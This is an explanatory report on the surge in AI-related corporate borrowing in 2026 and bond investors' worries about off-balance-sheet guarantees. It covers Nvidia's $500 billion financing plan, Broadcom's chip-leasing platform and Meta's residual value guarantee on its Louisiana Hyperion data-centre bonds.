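# AI companies' borrowing and bond investors' worry over hidden liabilities, August 2026

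## What worried bond investors in August 2026

A corporate bond is a loan to a company, split into pieces that investors can buy and resell. In 2025 and 2026 a few technology companies sold record amounts of bonds to pay for data centres and the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. The most prominent were the five hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud and data-centre operations: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Forecasts in Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* put their combined spending at roughly $800 billion for 2026 and over $1 trillion for 2027, more than they could comfortably pay from their earnings.

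Investors had bought the bonds readily, but by August 2026 some were asking what else the borrowers and their chip suppliers had promised to pay. These promises included about $70 billion of guarantees that Meta and the chipmaker Broadcom had given to support other entities' debts. Neither company counted the guarantees as debt.

### The events of August

Bond investors grew uneasy before August. In July Amazon had to offer extra interest to complete a $25 billion bond sale, Fortune (2026) reported. Later that month the price of insuring Nvidia's debt against default jumped to a record, which The Next Web linked to about $750 billion of AI deals that Nvidia had announced or was negotiating.

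On Monday 10 August NVIDIA (2026) announced a plan to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for its customers' AI projects. It had signed memorandums of understanding with six financial firms (Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR) but had not yet reached final agreements. It is hard to tell how much of the money was new. Brush, King and Gillespie (2026), in *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment*, found few details on timing or structure, and executives indicated that deals already in the works would count towards the total. For holders of Nvidia's own bonds, the total mattered less than a post on X by Jensen Huang, the chief executive, who wrote that Nvidia might provide support for "up to 25% of an opportunity". This meant Nvidia could have to bear part of the loss if a customer's project failed. According to The Next Web's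 *Nvidia calms its own credit market*, the price of insuring Nvidia's debt had eased by 12 August, after Huang stressed that the 25% was a ceiling and applied only to certain deals.

In a note also dated 10 August and reported the next day, Bank of America analyst Tom Curcuruto lowered the recommendation on Broadcom's debt from "Buy" to "Neutral" because of uncertainty around the company's new financing platform. Broadcom, which makes custom AI chips, had launched the platform with Apollo and Blackstone in June. The platform's first deal, of about $35 billion, leased chips to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Wallstreetcn's *Concerns Over Debt Risk Prompt Bank of America to Downgrade Broadcom* (2026) misleadingly called the change a cut in Broadcom's credit rating. Rating agencies issue credit ratings, whereas this was a bank's advice to its clients. In the same note, Curcuruto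 raised the forecast for Broadcom's revenue and argued that the bonds already paid investors for most of the risk and had little room left to gain.

Broadcom's shares fell by nearly 7% at one point on Friday 14 August and closed down more than 5.9%, according to Longport's *AI-Style Financial Innovation*. That day Reuters had reported Curcuruto's estimate that the platform could carry $370 billion of senior debt (debt that is repaid first) by mid-2029. Benzinga's *Broadcom Plunges 5% as Its AI Boom Faces a $370 Billion Financing* (2026) linked the fall to that number but noted that Broadcom itself would not owe the $370 billion. Wallstreetcn had already published the number three days earlier, in its account of the Bank of America note.

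Bloomberg's report on the $70 billion followed on Saturday 15 August. In *AI债务狂潮背后*, a summary of the report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 龙 wrote that bond investors had been nervous about these obligations even before Nvidia's announcement. According to Al Bayan's *70 ملياراً من «الديون الخفية» تقلق مستثمري سندات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the total comes from three deals, two of Meta's and one of Broadcom's, so anything Nvidia promised under its new plan would add to it. On 17 August The Next Web (2026) reported that the bond investor Jeffrey Gundlach had warned others to watch for new asset classes that rest on financial engineering and "questionable" credit ratings.

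News reports then focused on the volume of borrowing. On 20 August, Dow Jones' *The AI Bond Bonanza Could be a Big Problem for the Stock* cited a Bank of America count of $309 billion of AI-related investment-grade debt so far in 2026, more than double the figure for all of 2025. At about the same time, SiliconANGLE relayed a report that Broadcom was seeking another $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt for chips and might guarantee part of it. On 27 August, Prime's *Долговой бум ИИ проверяет инвесторов на терпимость* (2026) reported that Matthias Reschke, JPMorgan's head of investment-grade finance in Europe, had told Bloomberg TV that day that the bank would keep testing the prices at which investors would take part.

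### Too many bonds for the buyers available

The volume of borrowing alone can hurt a bondholder. Suppose an investor paid $1,000 in August 2025 for a new ten-year hyperscaler bond with 4.75% interest, about the going rate at the time. The company pays $47.50 a year and returns the $1,000 in 2035. Those payments are fixed, but the bond's resale price can change.

A year later, Dow Jones reported, hyperscaler bonds due in 2035 yielded 5.7% on average. A buyer with $1,000 could now get about $57 a year elsewhere, so would not pay $1,000 for an old bond that pays $47.50 a year. The old bond would sell for about $935. At that price, the yearly interest and the $65 gain when the company repays the full $1,000 together give a return of 5.7% a year. This overall annual return is the bond's yield, and it rises when the price falls because the payments stay the same. Although the company has never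 missed a payment, an investor who sells in 2026 loses $65, while one who waits until 2035 still gets all the money owed.

Part of that rise in yield came from government bonds, because the US government was also paying more to borrow. To separate out that effect, investors look at the spread, the extra yield on a company's bond over a government bond of similar maturity. They measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The hyperscalers' average spread rose from 44 basis points to 105 over the year. Their yield rose by 95 basis points, 61 from the spread and 34 from government bonds, so about two-thirds of the increase was extra yield that investors demanded for lending to these companies.

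Each basis point of interest on a $25 billion bond sale costs the borrower $2.5 million a year, and Amazon offered an extra 18 to 21 basis points to attract buyers to its July sale.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Ratings of BBB- or Baa3 and above count as investment grade, and many pension funds and insurers will not buy debt rated lower. In August, one agency rated Broadcom A3 and two others rated it A-. Those ratings are three steps above the lowest investment-grade rating, so they would have to fall four steps before those investors stopped buying Broadcom's debt.

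A credit default swap, or CDS, is in effect insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. According to Dow Jones, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt cost $213,000 a year on 19 August, up from $43,000 a year earlier. The same cover for Alphabet's debt cost $56,000, up from $33,000. Hardly anyone expects Alphabet to default, but Dow Jones read the higher fees as a sign of concern about what the AI buildout costs now and whether it will pay off later.

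Investors worried that a large supply of new bonds could lower the value of the ones they held, even if no company defaulted. A company that wants to sell more bonds than investors will hold at the current yield has to offer a higher yield, and the prices of existing bonds then fall until their yields match. The expected sales were large enough to make this a practical concern, with Fortune reporting that the five hyperscalers were expected to sell $300 billion of bonds a year in the coming years. They had also begun to borrow abroad, in seven currencies so far in 2026, and in many of the smaller markets a single deal was enough to make them the biggest borrower outside finance, according to Prime.

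JPMorgan thought the market could absorb more debt. On 6 August, ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026) reported the bank's estimate that the hyperscalers had room for another $1.7 trillion of high-grade bonds. The bank attributed the recent weakness to investors holding out for better terms and thought the market was nowhere near its limit. Reschke agreed three weeks later. By then hyperscaler bonds paid about 55 basis points more than the debt of other US companies, which Reschke called a substantial premium, but Eastmoney's *摩根大通：AI巨头发债考验投资者承受力* (2026) reported Reschke as saying that nobody feared the bonds would go unsold.

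JPMorgan helps to sell these bonds, so its confidence is unsurprising, but it may well be right that "there is always a price" that will attract buyers. Much of the disagreement over supply depends on whether the speaker already owns the bonds. The holder of the $1,000 bond above is down $65 because the price fell to a level that attracted new buyers. The terms looked good to those buyers. Mohit Mittal, a chief investment officer at the bond manager PIMCO, argued in August that a lot would have to go wrong for lenders to the hyperscalers to do badly from that point.

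### Promises that reported debt does not show

Bondholders can see the supply of ordinary bonds because the size and price of each sale are public. The hidden liabilities that worried them are harder to find and much harder to value.

Many of them involve a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that exists to borrow money and own particular assets. Suppose an SPV borrows $100 million at 6%, buys AI chips and leases them to an AI developer for five years. Rent of about $24 million a year is enough to pay the interest and repay the loan. The debt belongs to the SPV, so neither the developer that uses the chips nor the chipmaker that sold them lists it among its own debts.

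Lenders may still hesitate, because the developer might stop paying and used chips might sell for very little. So the chipmaker adds a guarantee. If the developer defaults and the chips sell for less than the SPV owes, the chipmaker will pay the difference. For example, if the developer stops paying after two years, the SPV still owes about $63 million. If it sells the chips for $40 million, the chipmaker pays the remaining $23 million or so.

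Until that day the guarantee is a contingent liability, a payment the chipmaker will owe only if an uncertain event happens. US accounting rules require a company to record such a liability only when a loss is probable and can be reasonably estimated. Otherwise the company can just describe it in the notes to its accounts. In the example, the chipmaker's reported debt could stay at zero for the first two years even though the obligation existed throughout.

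The worry predated August. In March three officials at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, described how hyperscalers were financing expansion off their balance sheets, often with private credit firms, which lend outside the banks and the public bond market. Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) reported their concern that insurers and private credit funds were becoming more exposed to the same few companies. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the arrangements are legitimate and that the companies often disclose them in the notes to their accounts, so "hidden" is not quite the right word. The same article cited an estimate by the rating agency Moody's of $1.2 trillion in off-balance-sheet deals. That is far more than $70 billion, but it measures future rent, much of it on data centres still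 under construction. A guarantee is awkward to price because the company expects never to pay on it, whereas it expects to pay the rent on a lease it has signed.

Investors disagreed about how much this should trouble them. Mariya Entina, a portfolio manager at Gundlach's firm DoubleLine, saw companies gaming the system to get the best possible rating, and feared that the engineering covered up financial reality. John Lloyd of Janus Henderson, another investment manager, replied in effect that the guarantees would cost money only in extreme conditions. Growth in the use of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and bill their models' work, would have to collapse, and he saw no sign of that. In his view, the companies were trying to finance these obligations, not hide them.

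Lloyd's point about intent seems fair, given the disclosures, but it does not settle the question of price. Broadcom's bonds had already moved, and in early August their spreads were 30 to 45 basis points wider than those of chipmakers with little AI business, such as Texas Instruments and Qualcomm. Bank of America attributed the pressure to the leasing platform. Some investors were treating the platform's risks as partly Broadcom's own, and others might be buying CDS on Broadcom as a hedge. Broadcom's profits were growing strongly, and the bank did not think the guarantees threatened the company's ability to pay.

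The supply worry and the hidden-liability worry overlap because SPVs also need investors to buy their debt. A person familiar with Nvidia's plan told Brush and colleagues that its vehicles could borrow up to tens of billions of dollars at a time, partly through bonds, with the first deals due within months. Investors would have to absorb that debt in addition to the hyperscalers' own. Where Nvidia had agreed to share losses, its existing bondholders would be exposed to the new debt even if they bought none of it.

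## How much AI companies borrowed, and why the totals differ

The hyperscalers are very profitable, and until 2025 they paid for most of their data centres without borrowing. They then began to borrow heavily because their building plans grew faster than their income.

### Why profitable companies borrow

A company's operating cash flow is the money its business brings in after everyday costs such as wages, electricity and tax. Capital expenditure is what it spends on things that last for years, here mostly data centres and chips. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. A company with $100 billion of operating cash flow that spends $60 billion on data centres has $40 billion of free cash flow. If it spends $120 billion instead, its free cash flow is minus $20 billion, and it has to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

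The hyperscalers had plenty of spare cash when the AI boom began. The Dallas Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, cited estimates of $500 billion to $600 billion of AI investment since 2023, much of which the companies appeared to have paid for from their own earnings. Their budgets then jumped. The table below compares the five companies' capital expenditure, which the fund manager Vanguard compiled for Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*, with their bond sales, as counted by J.P. Morgan Asset Management.

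| Year | Capital expenditure | Bonds sold | Bonds as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $241 billion | $17 billion | 7% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $109 billion | 26% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $777 billion | $279 billion | 36% |
| 2027 (forecast) | $1.08 trillion | $220–300 billion | 20–28% |

The last column is approximate because companies use some of the bond money to repay old debt. Even so, bonds fell far short of covering the increase. The five companies needed about $307 billion from sources other than bonds in 2025 and would need about $498 billion in 2026, roughly 60% more.

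It is less clear whether spending had already overtaken operating cash flow by the summer of 2026. J.P. Morgan Asset Management wrote on 5 August that free cash flow was no longer enough to fund the buildout, and Dow Jones quoted Morgan Stanley strategists who expected capital spending to exceed cash flow. In a discussion published by Goldman Sachs (2026), Amanda Lynam, its head of credit strategy research, said only that spending was "quickly approaching" operating cash flow. A November study by the St. Louis Fed examined ten large US technology companies and found that the data-centre builders' AI investment nearly matched their operating cash flow, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026).

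The totals differ partly because they cover different periods. The St. Louis data end in early 2026, whereas Morgan Stanley was looking ahead. The Economist's *Who will pay for the trillion-dollar tech boom* cites Morgan Stanley's estimate of a $1.5 trillion gap between spending and cash flow over three years. Even a company whose spending only matches its operating cash flow has nothing left for dividends, share buybacks or a bigger budget next year.

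Companies also have reasons to borrow before they run out of money. Lynam said the hyperscalers expect to wait between three months and two years for an investment to start earning revenue, so a company that doubles its spending pays more well before any extra income arrives. The hyperscalers also had little debt to begin with. Lynam noted that they talk about strong balance sheets without promising to keep a particular credit rating, which leaves them free to borrow more. He thought the investments would probably still pay off at a slightly higher interest rate.

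### Bank of America's $456 billion

The Bank of America count that Dow Jones reported on 20 August covered more than investment-grade debt. By then companies had raised $456 billion for AI in public markets in 2026, of which $309 billion, or 68%, was investment-grade debt. The bank counted $136 billion of such debt for all of 2025.

Dow Jones did not break down the other $147 billion. Some of it was probably high-yield debt (bonds of companies rated below investment grade), because AI companies were selling a lot of that too. Share sales may account for much of the rest. Noto (2026), in *Wall Street’s Trillion-Dollar Bet*, put SpaceX's June share offering at about $75 billion and the July US listing of the memory-chip maker SK Hynix at about $27 billion. If Bank of America counted both, they would explain about $102 billion of the $147 billion. We don't know whether it did, since SpaceX also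 launches rockets and runs satellites, and SK Hynix is South Korean, while Dow Jones was writing about US companies.

The $456 billion figure is therefore a poor measure of debt. The $309 billion figure is better, but it excludes all borrowers without an investment-grade rating.

### Rival counts, from $132 billion to $680 billion

Other organisations gave very different totals for 2026. The largest, more than $680 billion, comes from the Federal Reserve's November financial stability report, as summarised in Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). At the end of November, 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026) put global AI-related borrowing at $599 billion. A month earlier, Wallstreetcn relayed a Bloomberg count of nearly $368 billion. These totals could all be correct, because they include different borrowers and different kinds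 of debt.

| Count | Period in 2026 | Total | Borrowers | Debt and currencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard, via Chief Investment Officer | To 31 July | $132 billion | Five hyperscalers | Bonds, probably in dollars only |
| J.P. Morgan Asset Management | First half | $194 billion | Five hyperscalers | Corporate bonds, probably in all currencies |
| Bank of America, via Dow Jones | To about 20 August | $309 billion | AI-related companies | Investment-grade debt; currencies not stated |
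| Bloomberg, via Wallstreetcn | To late October | $368 billion | Cloud companies and data-centre developers | Investment-grade and high-yield bonds worldwide |
| Goldman Sachs | To about 22 July | $489 billion | Hyperscalers and the wider AI sector | Debt of several kinds; currencies not stated |
| 金融界 | To late November | $599 billion | AI-related borrowers | Bonds, leveraged loans and private debt worldwide |
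| Federal Reserve, via Lichtenberg | To October | Over $680 billion | Borrowers tied to "advanced computing" | Public debt and some private securities; currencies not stated |

Vanguard and J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted the same five companies, but Vanguard's total is $62 billion lower even though it covers an extra month. This is probably because Vanguard counted only bonds in dollars, as its comparison with the supply of US investment-grade debt suggests. Goldman Sachs, which described its figures as global, also put the hyperscalers' total at $194 billion. Currency cannot explain all the differences between Vanguard's and J.P. Morgan Asset Management's totals, because Vanguard's was higher for 2024, at $20.1 billion against $17 billion.

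In practice, these "five hyperscaler" totals may describe only four borrowers. JPMorgan noted in August that Microsoft had not sold a bond since 2017.

Goldman Sachs' total is larger because it also includes debt issued by the rest of the AI sector, such as data-centre builders and vehicles that finance a single project. 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026) gave the exact figure, $489 billion, on 22 July. The hyperscalers had issued about 40% of it, and the rest of the sector had issued the remaining $295 billion or so.

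The $295 billion matters to bondholders worried about hidden liabilities because it can include debt that depends on a hyperscaler's lease or a chipmaker's guarantee. An investor who looked only at the $194 billion would miss that debt.

Some of this debt is also missing from the indices that investors use to follow the market. J.P. Morgan Asset Management pointed to "144A-for-life" bonds, which companies sell only to large institutions and never register for sale to the public. Bloomberg's main index of US corporate bonds excludes them, although its broader index includes them. These bonds make up a growing share of data-centre finance.

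Bloomberg's own count of borrowing includes high-yield bonds but covers only cloud companies and data-centre developers, so it presumably excludes chipmakers such as Nvidia, which sold $25 billion of bonds in June. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gave what seems to be the same $368 billion figure but labelled it investment-grade AI debt.

Bloomberg's total was more than six times that of a year earlier, which implies a total of less than about $61 billion by late October 2025. J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted $109 billion from the hyperscalers alone for all of 2025, so they must have borrowed heavily in the last two months of the year. A comparison of full years will therefore show slower growth. The $599 billion, for instance, is about 2.7 times the $226 billion for all of 2025.

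The gap between $599 billion and $680 billion is the hardest to explain. The Federal Reserve's count ends about a month earlier and, according to EconoTimes, leaves out Section 4(a)(2) placements, a type of private debt that companies sell directly to investors without a public offering. Both differences should make the Federal Reserve's total smaller.

The Federal Reserve probably uses a broader definition of "advanced computing" borrowing than other counts do. It counted $130 billion for 2023, when the five hyperscalers sold only about $17 billion of bonds, according to Vanguard. For 2024, Goldman Sachs found just $10 billion of AI-related investment-grade debt. The Federal Reserve must therefore have included a good deal of debt that would not qualify as AI borrowing in other counts, so its $680 billion figure is a poor guide to how much borrowing AI has added.

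These totals measure new borrowing, some of which replaces old borrowing, so they don't show how much the companies owe. Suppose a developer takes out a $1 billion construction loan in 2026 and repays it with a $1 billion bond in 2027. A count of loans and bonds would record $2 billion of borrowing over the two years, but the developer never owes more than $1 billion. J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects many such refinancings as data centres open.

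The Federal Reserve estimated that public debt tied to advanced computing exceeded $1.1 trillion in October, but said private lending made the full total harder to measure. It also looked at all the debt that seven companies (the five hyperscalers, Broadcom and Nvidia) reported, whether for AI or not. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) put that debt above $800 billion by the middle of 2026, whereas Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that it would pass $800 billion before the end of the year. Neither version includes the guarantees or leases that have not yet begun.

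### A record year for corporate bonds

Yicai's *美国投资级债券发行规模势创年度纪录* (2026) reported that US investment-grade bond sales for the year reached $1.76 trillion on Monday 26 October. That passed the record of $1.75 trillion set in 2020, when companies borrowed heavily during the pandemic. Nine deals in 2026 had raised at least $25 billion each. Eight were by technology companies, and the other was by Skydance, which was borrowing to pay for an acquisition.

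Estimates of AI's share of the market vary as much as the totals do. Vanguard put the five hyperscalers at 11% of US investment-grade bond supply up to July. Zach Ablon, who runs Goldman Sachs' credit sales desk, put all AI-related issuers at about 18%, up from 7% in 2025. The Federal Reserve's figure is about 31%, but it excludes banks and other financial companies, and banks are among the biggest sellers of bonds. For example, if banks sold $400 of bonds in a $1,000 market and AI companies sold $180, AI's share would be 18% of the whole market but 30% of the market without banks.

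Governments and companies worldwide had sold a record $6.61 trillion of bonds by late October, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026). Cloud companies and data-centre developers accounted for about a third of the increase over 2025. The same article ranked Amazon as the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, ahead of France and the United Kingdom.

That ranking is hard to accept as stated. dwealth.news' *The AI Investment Story Moves from Equity to Debt* cited a Bank of England finding in July that the five hyperscalers together had issued about as much as the British government, so Amazon alone can hardly have issued more. The ranking probably leaves out the regular auctions at which governments sell most of their bonds.

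### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Forecasters kept having to raise their estimates. In a report on Friday 7 August, JPMorgan strategists led by Erica Spear raised their forecast for 2026 bond sales by technology, media and telecoms companies from $450 billion to $540 billion, according to 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026). JPMorgan expected $317 billion of that to come from the hyperscalers. About three-quarters of the $90 billion increase came from other technology companies, whose forecast rose from $78 billion to $146 billion, largely because of Nvidia's bond sale in June.

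Two days earlier, JPMorgan's fund-management arm had forecast $279 billion for the same five hyperscalers. Goldman Sachs expected about $250 billion. JPMorgan's $317 billion is probably higher because it appears to include about $85 billion of data-centre project finance, in which an SPV borrows to build a particular site. Goldman Sachs explicitly left project finance out. Without that $85 billion, JPMorgan's forecast would be $232 billion, the lowest of the three.

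By late November, EconoTimes was citing estimates of $228 billion to $296 billion for the five companies' bond sales in 2026. Goldman Sachs' forecast and the fund managers' $279 billion fall within that range. JPMorgan's $317 billion is above it, which makes sense if the range excludes project finance.

Forecasts for the wider sector look too low. In June, the San Diego Sun's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling* reported that the bank expected global AI-related debt sales to exceed $570 billion in 2026, after $236 billion in the first five months. If the two counts are comparable, the $599 billion total had passed that forecast with a month of the year left. June was the busiest month, with $115 billion of new debt, followed by November, with $80 billion before the month had ended.

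Forecasts for 2027 differ on whether borrowing will rise or fall. J.P. Morgan Asset Management forecast hyperscaler bond sales of $220 billion to $300 billion, so sales could fall or rise a little. Goldman Sachs expected debt to pay for 35% of the hyperscalers' capital spending, up from 33% in 2026. That would be about $380 billion of the $1.08 trillion in spending that analysts expected. Goldman forecast a further $300 billion of project finance and other data-centre deals.

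How much the companies borrow depends largely on how fast their operating cash flow grows. If AI services earn more in 2027, the hyperscalers can pay for more of their data centres themselves, and the lower forecast becomes more plausible. If the income arrives late, they will have to borrow more or build less.

Goldman Sachs also estimated that the hyperscalers could add about $2 trillion of debt and still have a reasonable amount for investment-grade companies. But Lynam thought the bond market would set a lower limit, because investors avoid putting too much money into one borrower. If each of the five hyperscalers had as much debt in the dollar investment-grade market as one of the largest US banks, together they could add about $510 billion there. Some clients told Lynam that even this estimate was generous, since they already owned a lot of technology shares.

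At the pace Goldman Sachs expected, the hyperscalers would sell roughly $435 billion of bonds between mid-2026 and the end of 2027. Selling them all in dollars would use up about 85% of the $510 billion. Lynam expected them to borrow increasingly in other currencies and from private lenders.

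## How a residual value guarantee works, and Meta's use of it

The $70 billion of promises from Meta and Broadcom are residual value guarantees, in which a company agrees to pay the difference, up to a limit, if an asset turns out to be worth less than an agreed amount.

### From the loan to the guarantee payment

Data-centre deals work in much the same way as the chip lease described earlier: an SPV borrows to pay for the asset, leases it out and repays its lenders from the rent. If the tenant leaves or stops paying, the SPV can sell the asset or, as 龙 noted, lease it to someone else. If that does not raise enough to repay the lenders, this formula gives the guarantor's bill:

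> payment = min(limit, max(0, debt outstanding − amount recovered))

The inner part is the shortfall, or zero if the sale raises enough to repay the debt. The outer part caps the payment at the limit.

The guarantor owes nothing until a trigger event that the contract defines, such as a missed payment or a decision to end the lease. A fall in the asset's value does not trigger the guarantee by itself. If chips lost 90% of their value while the tenant kept paying rent, the SPV would still repay its lenders on time and the guarantor would pay nothing.

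In a hypothetical example, an SPV buys chips for $12 billion. It raises $10 billion by selling senior notes, which it will repay evenly over five years, and $2 billion from investors who agree to be paid after the senior lenders. The company leasing the chips from the SPV defaults after two years, when the SPV still owes $6 billion on the senior notes.

If the chips sell for 40% of what they cost, the SPV receives $4.8 billion and the guarantor pays the remaining $1.2 billion. If they sell for 15%, the SPV receives $1.8 billion and the guarantor pays $4.2 billion. The senior lenders get all their money back in both cases if the guarantee's limit is at least $4.2 billion. With a limit of $3 billion, they would lose $1.2 billion in the second case. The investors who put up the other $2 billion get nothing from either sale.

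The bill also depends on when the default happens, because the SPV owes less each year. The table leaves out unpaid interest and the cost of selling the chips, and assumes the limit is high enough to cover any shortfall.

| Default after | Senior notes outstanding | Resale price needed to repay them | Guarantor pays if chips fetch 40% of cost | Guarantor pays if chips fetch 15% of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
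| 1 year | $8 billion | 67% of cost | $3.2 billion | $6.2 billion |
| 2 years | $6 billion | 50% of cost | $1.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 3 years | $4 billion | 33% of cost | Nothing | $2.2 billion |
| 4 years | $2 billion | 17% of cost | Nothing | $0.2 billion |

A four-year-old chip will probably sell for less than a one-year-old chip, so the resale price falls while the SPV repays the debt. The guarantor is safe as long as the SPV repays the debt faster than the chips lose value.

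### Meta's data centre in Louisiana

Meta began building a data-centre campus called Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024. It owned the campus alone at first, then looked for outside money. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (September 2025) reported that a bidding war had started among lenders, largely because Meta had offered a guarantee.

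On 21 October 2025 Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm known for private credit. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. They agreed to split about $27 billion in development costs in proportion to their stakes, so the funds' share is about $21.6 billion and Meta's is about $5.4 billion.

That money pays for buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not for chips. The guarantee therefore covers property that should last much longer than the chips in the invented example. In the slides for a talk, *Data Centers* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, put the useful life of power equipment at 30 to 35 years and that of AI chips at four to six.

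Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings to the venture. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, put the price of Blue Owl's 80% stake at only about $2.5 billion, which probably leaves out money that Blue Owl had borrowed.

The borrower was an SPV called Beignet Investor. It issued $27.3 billion of debt, which S&P rated A+, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. The bonds pay 6.58% interest, and Beignet repays them in instalments until they mature in 2049. PIMCO bought nearly $18 billion of them, or about two-thirds.

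Accounts differ on who owns Beignet. Van Nieuwerburgh treats it as the joint venture itself, whereas Meta described the bonds as part of the money Blue Owl was raising for its side of the venture. Meta's description fits the numbers better. Beignet borrowed $5.7 billion more than Blue Owl's share of the development costs, presumably to cover interest on the bonds, which would come to roughly $6 billion before Meta starts paying rent in 2029.

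### Four-year leases and twenty-year bonds

Companies used to sign initial data-centre leases of 10 to 15 years. According to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026), some now sign for as little as four years because they worry that chips will become obsolete and that AI may not prove profitable. Meta's leases at Hyperion begin in 2029 and last four years, about as long as a generation of chips stays in use. Meta can renew them for a total of up to 20 years.

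In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Meta put the rent for the first four years at about $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. Twenty years at that rent would cost about $62 billion, but Meta has committed to only the first four. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the arrangement as five consecutive leases, which is accurate only if Meta renews each time.

Beignet would repay very little of the debt during the first lease. The table below shows roughly how much it would still owe each time Meta could leave. The table assumes equal yearly payments of about $2.5 billion from 2029 to 2049, but the actual schedule may be different.

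| Lease ends in | Years of rent paid | Bonds still outstanding (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 4 | $24.2 billion |
| 2037 | 8 | $20.3 billion |
| 2041 | 12 | $15.1 billion |
| 2045 | 16 | $8.5 billion |

Most of the early payments go toward interest, as with a mortgage. If Meta left in 2033 and nobody else wanted the campus, the bondholders would still be owed nearly nine-tenths of the money they lent. Few investors would lend for 20 years with only a four-year lease as backing, so Meta added the guarantee.

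### What Meta promised

Meta may have to pay if it ends a lease or chooses not to renew one. Its quarterly report refers to "certain other conditions" as well, without listing them. For each property, the most it could owe is:

> maximum payment = max(0, guarantee threshold − fair value)

The threshold is an agreed minimum value for the property. For the whole campus, it starts at about $28 billion, slightly more than the debt, and falls over time. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's slides, the amounts are set so that Beignet can repay the bonds. The threshold is also the limit in the general formula, because Meta would owe the full amount only if the property were worth nothing.

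Suppose the threshold has fallen to $24 billion by 2033 and Meta leaves the whole campus. Meta would pay up to $6 billion if the campus is worth $18 billion, and nothing if it is worth $24 billion or more.

Meta calculates the shortfall for each property separately, so a gain on one building may not make up for a loss on another. If two buildings each had a threshold of $5 billion, and one was worth $6 billion and the other $3 billion, their combined value would be $1 billion below their combined thresholds, but Meta would owe up to $2 billion on the second building.

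How the parties measure the value also matters. Meta's report refers to fair value, an estimate of what the property would fetch in an orderly sale. Van Nieuwerburgh describes an actual sale, after which Meta covers any shortfall from the guaranteed minimum. The two methods could produce quite different values for a huge campus in rural Louisiana that Meta designed for its own use. If the venture had to sell quickly, it might get much less than a valuer had estimated, and someone would have to bear the difference.

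The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. If Meta renews its leases for the last time in 2045, it will owe rent until 2049, when the bonds mature, so the lenders should no longer need the guarantee.

Meta would make any guarantee payment to the joint venture, and the money would then have to pass through Beignet to reach the bondholders. In its report, Meta judged such payments "not probable" and therefore recorded no liability. It also left the venture's debt out of its accounts, saying it does not control the decisions that most affect the venture's finances.

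Meta disclosed a maximum possible loss of $45.99 billion from the venture as of 31 March 2026. That includes about $28 billion for the guarantee, $12.31 billion in rent and $2.37 billion for its existing stake. The remaining $3.3 billion or so is money Meta still expects to put into construction. Meta is very unlikely to lose the whole amount, because the rent pays for four years' use of a data centre and the guarantee would cost $28 billion only if the campus became worthless before the threshold began to fall.

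### What each side gained

According to The Information, S&P's analysts considered the project itself fairly risky, but Meta's backing, including the guarantee, made the bond safer for the lenders. The bond's A+ rating was one step below Meta's own AA-.

They also earned more than they would have on Meta's own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated the extra yield at 100 to 120 basis points, which adds between $5 billion and $5.7 billion in interest over the life of the debt. Meta pays for this through its rent.

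After the sale, the bonds rose from 100 to 110 cents on the dollar, and their yield fell from 6.58% to 5.68%. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that PIMCO gained about $2 billion. Investors would evidently have accepted a lower rate, but Beignet needed to raise an unusually large sum through an unfamiliar kind of deal, so it may have had to offer a high rate to be sure of selling all the bonds.

Schmedders (2026) wrote in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that PIMCO had sold about half its holding of the bonds by late October 2026, before a flood of new debt pushed bond prices down.

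Blue Owl's funds got most of a $30.4 billion project while putting in little of their own money, because debt made up about 90% of the project's value. Schmedders, a finance professor at the business school IMD, cited Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the project would have $1.12 in cash for every $1 it owed in debt payments. Lenders could accept this thin margin mainly because they trusted Meta to pay the rent.

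Meta presented the short leases as a source of flexibility. It can leave after four years if it no longer needs the campus, whereas an owner would have to find a buyer. But the guarantee removes much of that flexibility, because Meta may have to pay to leave if weak demand has lowered the campus's value. In the example above, Meta would owe nothing if it left when the campus was worth $24 billion, but up to $6 billion if the campus was worth $18 billion.

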